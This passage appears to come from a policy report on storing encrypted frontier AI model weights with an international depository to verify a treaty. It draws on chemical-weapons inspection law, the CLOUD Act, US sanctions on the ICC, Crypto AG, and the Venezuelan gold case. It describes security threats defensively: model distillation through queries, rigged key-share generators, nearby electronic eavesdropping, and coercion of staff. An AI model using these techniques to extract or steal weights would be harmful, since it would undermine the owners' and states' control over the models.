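In both countries, information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner can still share it in confidence without losing legal protection, as when a company gives a supplier a secret design under contract. A sealed deposit should easily pass this test because neither the depository nor B can read the file alone.

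A competitor accused of stealing the weights might point out that the developer had let two of the three key shares go abroad, one to a rival government. The developer could answer that the treaty required this and bound every holder to secrecy. Its answer would be stronger if the deposit contract repeated those duties and the depository logged each use of a share.

Testing is the weaker point, because B's engineers could collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, a technique called distillation. The treaty should cap the number of questions they may ask and keep the answers in the vault.

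A's government might also have to pay the developer. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so a government that discloses them after promising confidentiality may owe compensation. Monsanto had no claim to compensation for data it submitted when the law already allowed disclosure. Congress should therefore set the conditions of release before the first deposit.

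Commercial secrecy can block an entire agreement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention over concerns about proprietary information. Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept more transparency about AI if they think the risks are greater.

### The chemical samples that may not leave the United States

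The closest precedent for dealing with a ban on foreign deposit is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors may take samples at a chemical plant and analyse them on site. If the on-site analysis is inconclusive, they may send samples to laboratories certified by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

The U.S. Senate (1997) approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997, subject to 28 conditions. Condition 18 required the President to certify, before the country joined, that no sample collected in the United States would be sent to a laboratory outside the country. Clinton (1997) gave that assurance in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*. When he accepted the conditions, Clinton had reserved the President's constitutional authority over diplomacy and treaties, but Congress wrote the ban into the implementing law of October 1998,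 and it is still in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* explains the restriction as a way to protect national security and companies' confidential information. The opening statement at a hearing that April, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, raised the possibility that foreign competitors would use the treaty for industrial espionage. OTA, Congress's technology assessment office, had accepted in 1993 that inspections could put valuable trade secrets at risk, but thought companies could reduce the danger by preparing in advance.

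The chemical industry did not ask for the ban. In *Still Rudderless*, an assessment of the convention's first two years, Smithson writes that the industry firmly supported the treaty and had called its inspection burdens reasonable. The Senate could likewise forbid a deposit that AI developers support.

The ban would matter most in a disputed case, when inspectors would most need outside analysis because nobody would trust the accused state's own laboratory. Its defenders could say that it would seldom matter. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, says that inspectors would rarely need outside analysis, since they carry their own equipment, but adds that a detailed laboratory analysis might then be crucial to showing whether a country had cheated.

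Smithson writes that two countries soon told José Bustani, the head of the OPCW, that they would copy the exemption. By 2001, India and Russia had taken steps to duplicate American exemptions, according to Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. They might have refused foreign analysis anyway. As Smithson notes, every government was inclined to avoid the stricter provisions, and the American law gave them an excuse that Washington could hardly criticise.

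American officials suggested repairing the damage by giving the inspectors a mobile laboratory developed by the Defense Department. Smithson thought this would fail because the laboratory lacked OPCW accreditation and other governments would doubt an American analysis of an American sample. American laboratories at Edgewood and Livermore have since held OPCW accreditation. Accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent, but its staff still work for the state under inspection.

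The precedent suggests that the Senate could approve an AI treaty and still keep American weights at home. Senators would have more reason to worry about weights than about a chemical sample, because a sample reveals what was in one tank, while a thief can run a stolen model indefinitely. But a depository can store weights without being able to read them, whereas a foreign laboratory has to examine a sample to analyse it. The Senate is therefore more likely to forbid testing a readable model in Geneva than storing an encrypted one there. B would probably adopt whatever restriction A did, so A's negotiators should consider what they would lose from B's restriction before they ask for an exemption.

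The Senate also required that, before sharing American intelligence with the OPCW, officials normally remove anything that reveals its sources and conclude that a leak would do "no more than minimal damage" to national security. A classified frontier model could not meet that standard. Under another condition, if an OPCW employee leaks an American company's secrets and causes it a loss, the President has 270 days after notifying Congress to certify that the employee's immunity has been waived. Otherwise, the United States withholds half its annual contribution until the matter is resolved. A depository that wants American deposits should have a rule for waiving a leaker's immunity from the start.

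### Confidentiality rules and the national security exclusion

To guard against spying, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a confidentiality annex that requires the OPCW to classify sensitive information, limit access to staff who need it, and bind them to secrecy. An inspected state may take measures to protect its secrets as long as it demonstrates compliance. If a staff member leaks information, the Director-General investigates and may waive that person's immunity. A special commission hears disputes between a state and the organisation. But the annex exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, which an AI developer with billions of dollars at stake would find hard to accept.

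The annex is meant to protect secrets once they have left the country, but the Senate did not consider that protection enough for samples. American regulations also limit what inspectors can learn inside the country. Under *§ 717.3* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the analysis of a sample may be restricted to whether listed chemicals are present, unless the parties agree otherwise. A test of an AI model could likewise report only whether the model had passed an agreed threshold.

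The United States kept a much broader power in its Additional Protocol with the IAEA, an agreement in force since January 2009 that gives nuclear inspectors more information and access. The United States can exclude the agency wherever access would extend to "activities with direct national security significance", or to places and information connected with them, and it decides for itself when the exclusion applies. Most other countries' protocols have no such exclusion, but inspectors in the United States are not looking for a secret bomb programme, because the country already has nuclear weapons lawfully under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

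An AI treaty would not work with the same national security exclusion. It would exist to check A's and B's most capable models, nearly all of which have national security significance. If A could exclude any model on that ground, it would deposit its second-best model, and B would do the same. The confidentiality annex is a better starting point, with sealed storage added to address the Senate's distrust of it.

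### Keeping the model at home or sending less of it

If A's law still forbids sending the weights abroad, A and B have four main options. The first three comply with the ban and the fourth changes it.

| Design | What goes abroad | What assurance B loses |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed vault in A | Two key shares | B cannot reach the file if A closes the site or destroys the disks |
| Hash only | A short code for each model | B can recognise the model later but has no copy to test if A refuses to produce it |
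| Cleared version | An encrypted model without the secret material | B tests a different model from the one A uses, perhaps without its most dangerous abilities |
| Authorising statute | The full encrypted model and two key shares | B depends on A not repealing the law or refusing to apply it |

The 2-terabyte file might stay at home, in a sealed vault in Virginia, while B and the depository kept their key shares abroad. They could decrypt the file only if A gave them access to it. A would lose little by destroying the deposit, because it would still have the original. The shares mainly stop A from claiming that somebody opened the vault without authority.

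U.S. law on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention shows how A might treat visitors. An FBI agent accompanies nearly every inspection team, and no court can review the President's objection to an inspector. Inspectors may not see research data unless the convention requires it. An AI treaty would have to expressly require access to research data, because that is much of what B's engineers would need.

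B could recover some assurance if the vault were the depository's own inviolable premises, with guards from both sides. The chemical law forbids sending samples outside American territory. A similar ban on weights would allow a vault in an international building in Virginia, because the building is still on American territory. The depository would then need Congress to grant it absolute immunity, which it could do without if it stayed out of the United States. The chemical convention offers a small precedent. Smithson describes how an inspected state and the inspectors can agree to leave sensitive documents on site in a locked, sealed box for later teams.

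A matching vault in China would make the arrangement more equal. If A closed its vault, B could close its own. That might deter both from closing, but if both vaults did close, neither side would have a model to test.

Sending only a hash raises the fewest legal problems. However, someone who suspects what a short training record contains can hash the guess and compare the results, so the developer should add a long random number to each record before hashing it. A hash also does not show that A uses that model, or that A declared all its models.

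B could combine hashes with inspections at developers' offices. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, and possibly code reviews, but warns that states may find on-site inspections intrusive. Each of these checks needs A's continuing cooperation, whereas a deposit abroad is meant to remain useful after cooperation ends.

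A cleared version is worth having only if it predates any training on classified data, so the developer could deposit the last checkpoint saved before that training. Removing secrets afterwards is less reliable, since researchers have often recovered supposedly deleted knowledge by training a model a little more. A could also deposit a hash of the classified version and disclose how much computing power the extra training took. B would then know roughly how far the two models might differ, though a small amount of training on the right data can add a dangerous skill.

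Authorising the deposit by statute preserves most of its value. The US statute would have to override the classification rules, the Atomic Energy Act and any ban on foreign analysis, and specify which official may approve a deposit. China would need a matching law that covers both state secrets and important data. Congress has authorised sharing secrets with a former enemy before, in the 1994 amendment on nuclear weapons data, but a law that lets Chinese engineers test a classified American model would be far harder to pass.

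A sensible compromise would be to send encrypted copies of unclassified models to Switzerland, keep classified ones in inviolable vaults at home, and store a hash of every model in Geneva. A could still undermine this arrangement by classifying each new model. The treaty should therefore require A to report the hash, training computation and legal ground for every model it withholds, and let B withhold a similar model in return. It should also state that classifying a model after its deposit does not cancel a test or release already due.

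## Protecting staff, suppliers and keys from other states' orders

Even if A and B change their export and secrecy laws so that the file can go to Geneva, other governments can still give orders to the people and companies that look after it there. The United States can serve an order on an American cloud company, and China can ask a Chinese technician for help. A government can also forbid companies to deal with the depository, as the United States has done with the International Criminal Court in The Hague.

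### Disclosure orders to suppliers

Richardson and colleagues call the companies that run data centres "jurisdictional hooks", because they give their home government a legal claim over sites abroad. American companies operate 18% of the projects, but these account for 48% of investment value because they include many of the largest. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share by value is 56%. Chinese companies operate projects worth 5% of the total. The researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth another 36%. When those are excluded, American companies' share by value rises to three-quarters.

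These figures are rough. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, and it probably missed secret sites because it relied on public sources. Richardson and colleagues also warn that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on whether the government can enforce the claim and whether the company cooperates.

The best-known American law of this kind is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which grew out of a dispute over a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Ireland. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, the Supreme Court was about to decide whether such warrants reached data abroad when Congress changed the law. Under *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, a provider must preserve, back up or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is.

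*Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) describes possession, custody or control of data, rather than its location, as the determining factor. A company has possession of data on its own machines and custody of data it looks after for a customer. Control is harder to define, because some American courts require a legal right to obtain the data while others accept a practical ability to get it. A parent company in Seattle might therefore control files held by its Swiss subsidiary. A foreign company can also be covered if it is subject to American jurisdiction (Global Data Review, 2019).

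The Act applies only to providers of communication services and of remote storage or processing for the public, so it does not cover a manufacturer that sells the depository a disk. Police also need a warrant, based on probable cause of a crime, to get the contents of a customer's files, and they could not obtain one just to learn about China's latest model.

American courts can, however, fine a foreign company with an office in the United States for withholding records it keeps abroad. In the early 1980s a grand jury in Florida wanted records from the Caribbean branches of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with an office in Miami. Bank secrecy laws restricted disclosure, but an appeals court upheld fines of $25,000 a day, which came to more than $1.8 million.

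A supplier that has only the encrypted file cannot hand over a readable model, and the CLOUD Act does not require it to produce a key it never had. But the file is more useful to A or B, which each hold a key share, than to a stranger. If the United States obtained a Chinese developer's encrypted file from an American supplier in Geneva, it could keep the file for years and wait for someone to lose control of a second share.

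The CLOUD Act covers records about a customer as well as the customer's files. Access logs could show when tests took place and which engineers handled the key. What a supplier can disclose therefore depends on the work it does:

| Supplier | What it might have | Use to a state that holds one key share |
|---|---|---|
| Disk manufacturer | Sales records, serial numbers | Very little |
| Landlord of the server room | Visitor records, camera footage, perhaps access to the disks | Names of staff to approach, and possibly the encrypted file |
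| Cloud company storing the file | Encrypted file and access logs | One more share would open the file |
| Company running the test machine | Perhaps the readable model or a key share during a test | The whole model, unless a secure enclave keeps the operator out |

The depository should therefore own its disks and run the test machine with its own staff. A supplier can deliver and install equipment without keeping a user account on it.

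### Staff whose governments can give them orders

Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017, in translation) requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work". They must also protect any intelligence secrets they learn. A Chinese technician asked to help with this work could therefore break the law by telling the depository's director.

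It is unclear from the text whether Article 7 applies to a Chinese citizen working in Geneva. China Justice Observer notes that the intelligence agencies may work both inside and outside China, which suggests a wide reach. But the duty is to help "in accordance with the law", and Chinese officials have said that the law does not require companies to break other countries' laws. The penalty for obstruction is up to fifteen days' detention, unless the obstruction amounts to a crime. A technician with parents in Shanghai would probably worry more about what might happen to them than about this penalty.

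Western governments take the duty seriously. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the law as putting existing practice into statute, with some new principles. A bulletin from ODNI, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, warns that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals employed by American companies in China to help with intelligence work. Both documents come from governments that compete with China, and the American warning is about staff in China. They explain why A would distrust a Chinese employee, but they are not evidence that China has used Article 7 inside an international organisation.

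A state can also reach its own citizens abroad. American courts can subpoena a citizen abroad to testify or produce a document. Harry Blackmer, an oil executive who had moved to France, ignored two such subpoenas in the 1920s, and in 1932 the Supreme Court upheld a $30,000 fine for each. In 1952 the UN Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, began dismissing American staff who had refused to answer a Senate subcommittee's questions about communism. The UN's tribunal later awarded several of them compensation.

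Employees face more danger when they return to their home countries. In September 2018 Chinese authorities detained Meng Hongwei, then president of INTERPOL, during a visit to China. A Chinese court later sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery. The case may have had nothing to do with INTERPOL's files, but his position as president did not prevent his detention.

### How sanctions reached the International Criminal Court

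The International Criminal Court (ICC) has much of the legal protection that a depository would want. Its headquarters agreement with the Netherlands makes its premises and archives inviolable, and it has 125 member states, though the United States is not a member. In 2024 the Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, and in February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions against people involved in such cases.

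The sanctions first hit the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account and that his British bank accounts were frozen. He moved to Proton, a Swiss email provider. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the Court, but acknowledged the disconnection of the "sanctioned official". *Wenn Microsoft das Postfach sperrt* (2026) gives the blocked mailbox as one reason the Dutch government is building an open-source workspace for its civil servants.

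The United States then sanctioned judges and deputy prosecutors. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, said that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a French hotel. WorldNetDaily's *ICC judges demand U.S. remove sanctions against them* (2026), from a conservative outlet hostile to the Court, also reports judges' complaints about closed bank accounts and disrupted travel. In August 2026 the United States added the Court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye of Senegal (AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026)). Seye's case is more worrying for a depository's technicians because, like them, he is an employee rather than an elected official.

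The Court prepared for further US sanctions by paying salaries months in advance and deciding in October 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. In September 2026 it decided to stop using every system owned by a company under American jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026). Reports differ on who ended the relationship with Microsoft. ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reports that the Court gave up the software as a precaution. Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026), relying on a Russian agency's interview with the defence lawyer Gert-Jan Alexander Knops, reports that Microsoft withdrew.

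Buying from European suppliers did not solve the problem. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, also stopped serving the Court. American sanctions do not ordinarily bind a Dutch company acting in the Netherlands. But the 2025 order lets the United States sanction foreigners who materially support someone already under sanctions, and few companies would risk losing their American banks and software for one customer.

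On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the Court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of "crippling its ability to operate", as quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026) explains that the sanctions freeze the Court's property in the United States and any that Americans hold elsewhere, and that holders must report it to the Treasury. If the depository kept the encrypted file on disk space rented from an American company's branch in Geneva, similar sanctions could freeze the file.

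The Treasury exempted some activities from the sanctions through four licences, published in OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026). One lets activities needed to maintain the Court's operations continue for 180 days, until early April 2027. The State Department said this would give member states time to address American concerns, according to IANS's *US sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). The others cover telecommunications and software, pensions, and detainees. The software licence has no end date, according to a Dutch newspaper report relayed by Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). American suppliers can therefore still serve the Court lawfully, but only while the Treasury allows it.

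The effects have spread beyond suppliers to non-profit organisations, which often supply evidence and help witnesses. *Human rights orgs cut ties with ICC under US sanctions pressure* (Comiteau, 2026) reports that at least 20 of 100 such organisations surveyed had ended or considerably reduced their cooperation with the Court. American citizens who assist sanctioned officials also risk punishment. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine protected two human rights advocates on free speech grounds, but that argument would be unlikely to protect an engineer who repairs a cooling system.

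The International Criminal Court has vowed to continue its work and asked member states to secure its money and services. Three of its judges are suing the American government to overturn the US sanctions against them and the order authorizing those sanctions, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

The Netherlands could not prevent any of this, because a host state can keep American officials out of the Court's building but cannot make the US government issue a licence. Quell (2026), in *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC*, described the Dutch government preparing for the listing weeks beforehand.

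A depository would start in a better position because the United States would be a founding member, and a sealed vault needs far fewer services than a court with witnesses, detainees and victims in many countries. But it would still have to pay guards and engineers and buy spare parts for a test machine, and a later president who objected to China testing American models could use the same emergency powers against it.

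### Secret owners and eavesdroppers nearby

A supplier can also work for a foreign government without receiving an order. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a maker of cipher machines in the Swiss canton of Zug, for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein helped hide the buyers. Crypto AG sold more than 120 countries machines with ciphers that its owners could break. The German service remained an owner until the early 1990s, and the CIA until 2018.

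Most Crypto AG employees did not know about the company's foreign owners. Iran arrested one of these employees, the salesman Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. Journalists published the full story in February 2020, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found later that year that Swiss intelligence had known about the owners since 1993.

Crypto AG's customers chose the Swiss company partly because Switzerland was neutral. They could inspect the machines and see that their output looked random, but they could not see the weakness in the cipher. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western links and never became customers. China would have good reason to reject a depository whose encryption came from a single Swiss supplier.

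Splitting the key would not protect it if a supplier had rigged the device that makes the shares. In the small example at the start, the key is 7, the secret slope is 4 and the first share is 11. Anyone who can predict the slope needs only that one share, because 11 minus 4 is 7. The developer should combine random numbers from devices made by unconnected companies, so that the result is unpredictable as long as at least one device has not been rigged. It can also encrypt the file twice, using independently written programs for published ciphers, so that a flaw in one program does not expose the model.

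An attempt to hack the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, relied on being close to its building. In April 2018 four Russian military intelligence officers flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports and parked a rented car at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The boot held equipment for breaking into the OPCW's Wi-Fi network. The organisation was then examining the nerve agent used against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Dutch intelligence officers stopped the operation on 13 April and expelled the men.

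The inviolability of the OPCW's premises did not hinder the team, because nobody had entered them. The host's counter-intelligence service provided the protection, but because of the men's passports it could only send them home. According to the Dutch authorities, the team planned to go on to a Swiss laboratory at Spiez that analyses samples for the OPCW.

The depository can block an attack from a similar car by keeping the vault off every network and banning wireless equipment inside. Testing is riskier because computers give off faint electrical and radio signals that someone nearby may be able to interpret. The test room therefore needs shielding, and the host agreement should give the depository a say over who rents the neighbouring rooms. An outside repair workshop would need the same precautions, or it would become the easier target, as Spiez might have been.

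### Rules for staff and key shares

Technicians need immunity for their official acts, and it must continue after they leave. Otherwise a government could wait until a contract ended and then demand to know how the vault worked. The UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities protects experts on missions for what they say and do in their work, even after the mission ends. The depository's treaty should give the same immunity to every employee and contractor who enters the vault, and should let only the depository waive it.

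The treaty should also state that employees have this immunity against their own governments. The International Court of Justice considered a similar question after Romania stopped Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian working on a human rights report for the UN, from travelling to Geneva in 1987. The Court advised in December 1989 that he could rely on the UN convention against Romania, but by then he had been unable to leave the country for more than two years.

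Immunity from legal process also offers little protection against a quiet request from an intelligence officer. The depository can make such a request less useful by requiring two people of different nationalities for any work in the vault, at least one of them from neither A nor B. Two governments would then have to cooperate, or one would have to corrupt a foreigner as well as its own citizen. Passports don't fully show who could put pressure on someone, because people may have second nationalities, relatives abroad or debts. A third-country passport also doesn't protect its holder from sanctions, as the cases of Akane and Seye show.

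No employee should have the depository's whole key share. The depository can split it again among several officers in different places, so that an order to one of them produces nothing usable. This makes coercion harder but slows down an agreed release. The remaining officers must still be able to act if one dies or disappears. A and B should be able to inspect the log of every attempt to use the share.

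### Keeping suppliers and banks at work

The depository should assume that some suppliers will leave at short notice. It can buy disks and spare parts outright, use open-source software that no company can switch off, and contract with suppliers in several countries. It can also pay staff in advance, as the Court did, and hold a year's budget in Swiss francs, preferably at the Swiss central bank rather than at a commercial bank with a New York branch.

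Spreading contracts across suppliers helps only if they do not share the same weakness. ProcoliX left even though it was Dutch. Swiss, Korean and Brazilian suppliers could all depend on American chips or on payments in dollars. The test machines would be the most exposed, since supplying advanced AI chips to many countries already requires an American licence.

### What a blocking law can do

A blocking law forbids people to carry out certain foreign orders. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it a crime to perform an official act for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission, punishable by up to three years in prison, or more in serious cases. Such acts can include collecting evidence for a foreign authority. In 2021 Switzerland's highest court upheld the conviction of an asset manager who had given client files to the US Justice Department.

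Article 271 would give the depository's Swiss suppliers a good reason to refuse an American demand, but an American judge would not have to accept it. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign blocking law does not take away a court's power to order a party before it to produce evidence. A supplier could therefore face a fine in the United States if it refused, or prosecution in Switzerland if it complied.

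The Swiss law covers only acts on Swiss territory, so it may not reach an engineer who copies the disks remotely from Seattle. The depository has to close that gap itself by refusing all remote access. Article 271 could also interfere with agreed inspections, because B's engineers would be collecting evidence in Geneva for a foreign government. The host agreement should expressly authorise their work.

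Article 271 does not require anyone to keep serving a sanctioned customer. The EU's Blocking Statute goes further by forbidding people and companies in the EU to comply with the foreign sanctions laws listed in its annex. *Defending Justice* (2025), by the Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq, calls on the EU to use the statute to protect the Court, but concedes that governments have applied it little and in different ways.

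The EU had not done so by 9 November 2026. Its foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort that day, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). The chairs of five European Parliament bodies had called for its use a month earlier (The Brussels Times' *European Parliament condemns US sanctions on International Criminal Court* (2026)). In *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026), Reboul argues that the Commission should act before the American licence expires. Once the Commission acts, the Council and Parliament have two months to object. Amnesty International asks them to waive that period in *EU must shield ICC from US sanctions* (2026).

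Kallas has some reason to hesitate, because once the statute applied, a European bank could break European law by dropping the Court as a client and risk American penalties by keeping it. Knops doubts that EU protection would remove the danger for banks. Companies can also hide their motives. In 2021, in a case between an Iranian bank and a German telephone company, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may generally end a contract without giving reasons, and must prove that sanctions were not the reason only if the evidence suggests they were.

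Switzerland could pass a special law that forbids the depository's essential suppliers to obey foreign sanctions against it and compensates them for their losses. A local electricity company would then probably keep supplying power. A large bank would very likely still leave, because access to dollars would be worth more to it than the compensation.

### A promise by A and B not to compel

Since the most dangerous orders would come from A and B, they should promise not to give them. Article 100 of the UN Charter is a useful precedent. It forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The UN's dismissal of American employees in the 1950s shows how easily a powerful member can ignore the second part. The depository's treaty needs more detail:

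> No Party shall order or induce any person to disclose deposited material, key shares or the Depository's security arrangements, or to interfere with its work, except as this Treaty provides. No Party shall penalise any person for working for, supplying or paying the Depository. Each Party shall ensure that these rules prevail over its laws on evidence, intelligence and sanctions. These rules shall continue to apply for three years after a Party withdraws.

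The word "induce" covers bribes and threats as well as formal orders. The second sentence would rule out sanctions on the depository and on a company like ProcoliX. The third would require Congress to exempt the depository from the President's emergency economic powers and from the CLOUD Act. China could rely on the words "in accordance with the law" in Article 7 and pass a law excusing the depository's staff from helping its intelligence services. The three-year period would give the depository time to replace suppliers and staff from the state that had left.

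The promise binds only the states that sign it, so a fourth state with an important supplier or key share should sign too. Courts and licensing offices mostly act in the open, so B could complain quickly if A sanctioned the depository or demanded a file. A secret request to a technician might never come to light. A and B have to guard against such requests with split key shares and mixed teams, which still work when a party has broken the promise.

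## Settling ownership and who may instruct the depository

The depository's staff need to know whose orders to follow, even if no government can pressure them. Suppose that two weeks after a disputed election in A, a letter arrives in Geneva asking for the return of the 2-terabyte file. The letterhead is right, but nobody at the depository has heard of the official who signed the letter. The custody terms should already specify who owns the deposit, who may withdraw it, whose instructions the depository must obey, and what happens if two authorities claim to speak for the same depositor. Earlier keepers of money, gold, seeds and uranium have faced the same questions.

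### The hostage escrow and its certificate

The 1981 hostage escrow separated ownership from control. Algeria's central bank controlled the escrow at the Bank of England, and neither Iran, which owned the assets, nor the United States, which had frozen them, could move them alone. An award by the Iran-US Claims Tribunal (1986) describes separate accounts for gold, securities and dollars.

Algeria issued a declaration, and the United States and Iran each delivered a statement accepting it, so they did not have to sign a treaty with each other. *Statement of Adherence on the United States-Iran Agreement* (Carter, 1981) made the American undertakings binding once Algeria had both statements. A and B could use the same method if their legislatures would object to a joint signature.

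The release condition was the hostages' departure, which Algeria could check, so nobody had to judge whether Iran had acted in good faith. Once Algeria certified the departure, Trans-Lex's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* required an immediate transfer.

The declaration also set out what would happen if the deal failed. Until Algeria issued the certificate, either side could end its commitments on 72 hours' notice. The assets would return to the United States if Iran gave notice, or if the United States gave notice and 72 hours passed without a certificate. The keeper therefore would not have to decide for itself what to do with them.

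Of the $7.955 billion in escrow, $3.667 billion repaid loans from groups of banks and $1.418 billion stayed in reserve for disputed bank debts. Iran received the remaining $2.87 billion.

More Iranian money arrived later from bank branches inside the United States. Half of each payment went into a security account in the Netherlands until it held $1 billion. The account was for paying Americans who won claims against Iran before a new tribunal in The Hague. An American diplomatic note of July 1981, printed by Officiële Bekendmakingen (1981), records that both governments had agreed on the Dutch central bank as the keeper. It also mentions rules drawn up for a later convention with the host state.

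Iran had to top up the balance whenever awards reduced it below $500 million. Iran stopped doing so in late 1992, and in 2000 the tribunal found that it had failed to comply.

An AI deposit needs topping up too, because models quickly become outdated. The treaty could require A to deposit each new strongest model within 30 days of first using it. Iran's default suggests that breaching this duty needs a consequence, such as letting B withhold its own next deposit until A complies.

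### Two boards and one account

The Bank of England also holds gold for Venezuela's central bank. It would normally take instructions from that bank's board, but since 2019 two boards have each claimed to be the legitimate one.

The UK Supreme Court's *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021) recounts how this happened. Nicolás Maduro claimed victory in the presidential election of May 2018, which Britain considered deeply flawed. In February 2019 Britain recognised Juan Guaidó, the president of the National Assembly, as interim president. That July Guaidó appointed a board to manage the central bank's assets abroad. Venezuela's highest court declared the appointment void a week later.

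Each board gave the Bank of England instructions for gold then worth about $1.95 billion, roughly half of Venezuela's gold reserves according to *Deutsche Bank AG, London Branch (respondent) v Central Bank of Venezuela* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2023). In May 2020 Maduro's board sued the Bank for refusing its instructions. Five days later the Bank asked the court which board it should obey. Deutsche Bank had already gone to court over about $120 million from a gold swap, and the judge had appointed receivers to hold that money.

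In the Deutsche Bank case, an English judge wrote to the Foreign Secretary to ask whom the government recognised as Venezuela's head of state and head of government. The reply quoted the 2019 statement recognising Guaidó. English courts treat such answers as conclusive because, as Lord Atkin said in 1939, "Our state cannot speak with two voices on such a matter." The judges therefore did not investigate who actually governed Venezuela.

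The government's conduct was less clear than its statement. Britain kept an ambassador in Caracas, Maduro's ambassador stayed in London, and Guaidó's envoy never received diplomatic status. The Court of Appeal thought Britain might still recognise Maduro as president in practice, and wanted to ask the Foreign Office again. In December 2021 the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Britain recognised Guaidó and did not recognise Maduro for any purpose. English courts would therefore not question Guaidó's appointments unless they had to give effect to the Venezuelan judgments against those appointments.

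In July 2022 the High Court refused to recognise those judgments. Guaidó's board had won the trial but still did not get the gold. Fountain Court's *Permission to appeal granted and relief denied in Venezuela gold dispute* (2022) reports that the judge refused the declarations Guaidó's board wanted and gave Maduro's board permission to appeal.

Guaidó's interim government dissolved in January 2023, and Britain stopped recognising him. According to Linklaters' *Acts by Guaidó during his interim Venezuelan presidency*, the Court of Appeal held that his earlier acts were still acts of a foreign state. But Britain now recognised neither him nor Maduro, so the case went back to the Commercial Court, which had to decide how to proceed.

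Keeping disputed property also costs money. In the High Court's *Deutsche Bank AG, London Branch v Central Bank of Venezuela* (2023), Deutsche Bank, which had been paying the receivers, wanted to recover much of the cost from the $120 million. Maduro's board objected that the money had sovereign immunity. The judge rejected this because the central bank had waived immunity in the swap contract, in terms broad enough to cover court orders made before any arbitral award. The depository's terms should therefore specify who pays for storage during a dispute and limit any waiver to named claims.

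### Where the gold is now

American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and Delcy Rodríguez became acting president. The gold stayed in London. It was worth about $4 billion in September, according to *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The story also cited a Financial Times report that Rodríguez's government and the opposition were close to a deal to move the gold to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Under the deal, Rodríguez's government would gain legal control of the gold and could borrow against it, but not sell it immediately.

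On 28 October Rodríguez called the freeze theft and publicly demanded the gold back (Jamaica Observer, *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold*, 2026). The next month, delegations from the government and from the National Assembly elected in 2015 agreed on a plan to recover the gold, which included meetings with senior British officials (De La Cruz, *Delegations for National Dialogue define roadmap to recover Venezuelan gold*, Venezuelan state radio, 2026).

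The Bank of England still held Venezuela's gold after a British minister visited Caracas in December. MercoPress' *Venezuela presses London over gold held at the Bank of England* (2026) quotes the British embassy as explaining that the Bank cannot act until a new court order establishes who has authority over the reserves. The rival sides still have to return to court, even though they now largely agree that the gold should be released.

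### When foreign policy decides who controls a deposit

The British government says that it is not a party to the gold case and that the courts and the Bank are independent. But on 5 January 2026 the Foreign Secretary, Yvette Cooper, told the House of Commons that non-recognition of the Venezuelan government was the basis for the Bank's decision. She added that Britain was still withholding recognition to keep up pressure for a transition to democracy (debate record, Parallel Parliament, 2026).

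Each step that led to this result is defensible. The Bank did not want to choose between two boards, so it asked a judge. English judges leave foreign relations to the government, so they relied on its answer about whom it recognised. The government used recognition to influence events in Venezuela, as governments often do. British foreign policy therefore determined which board could control the gold, without any minister having to give the Bank an order.

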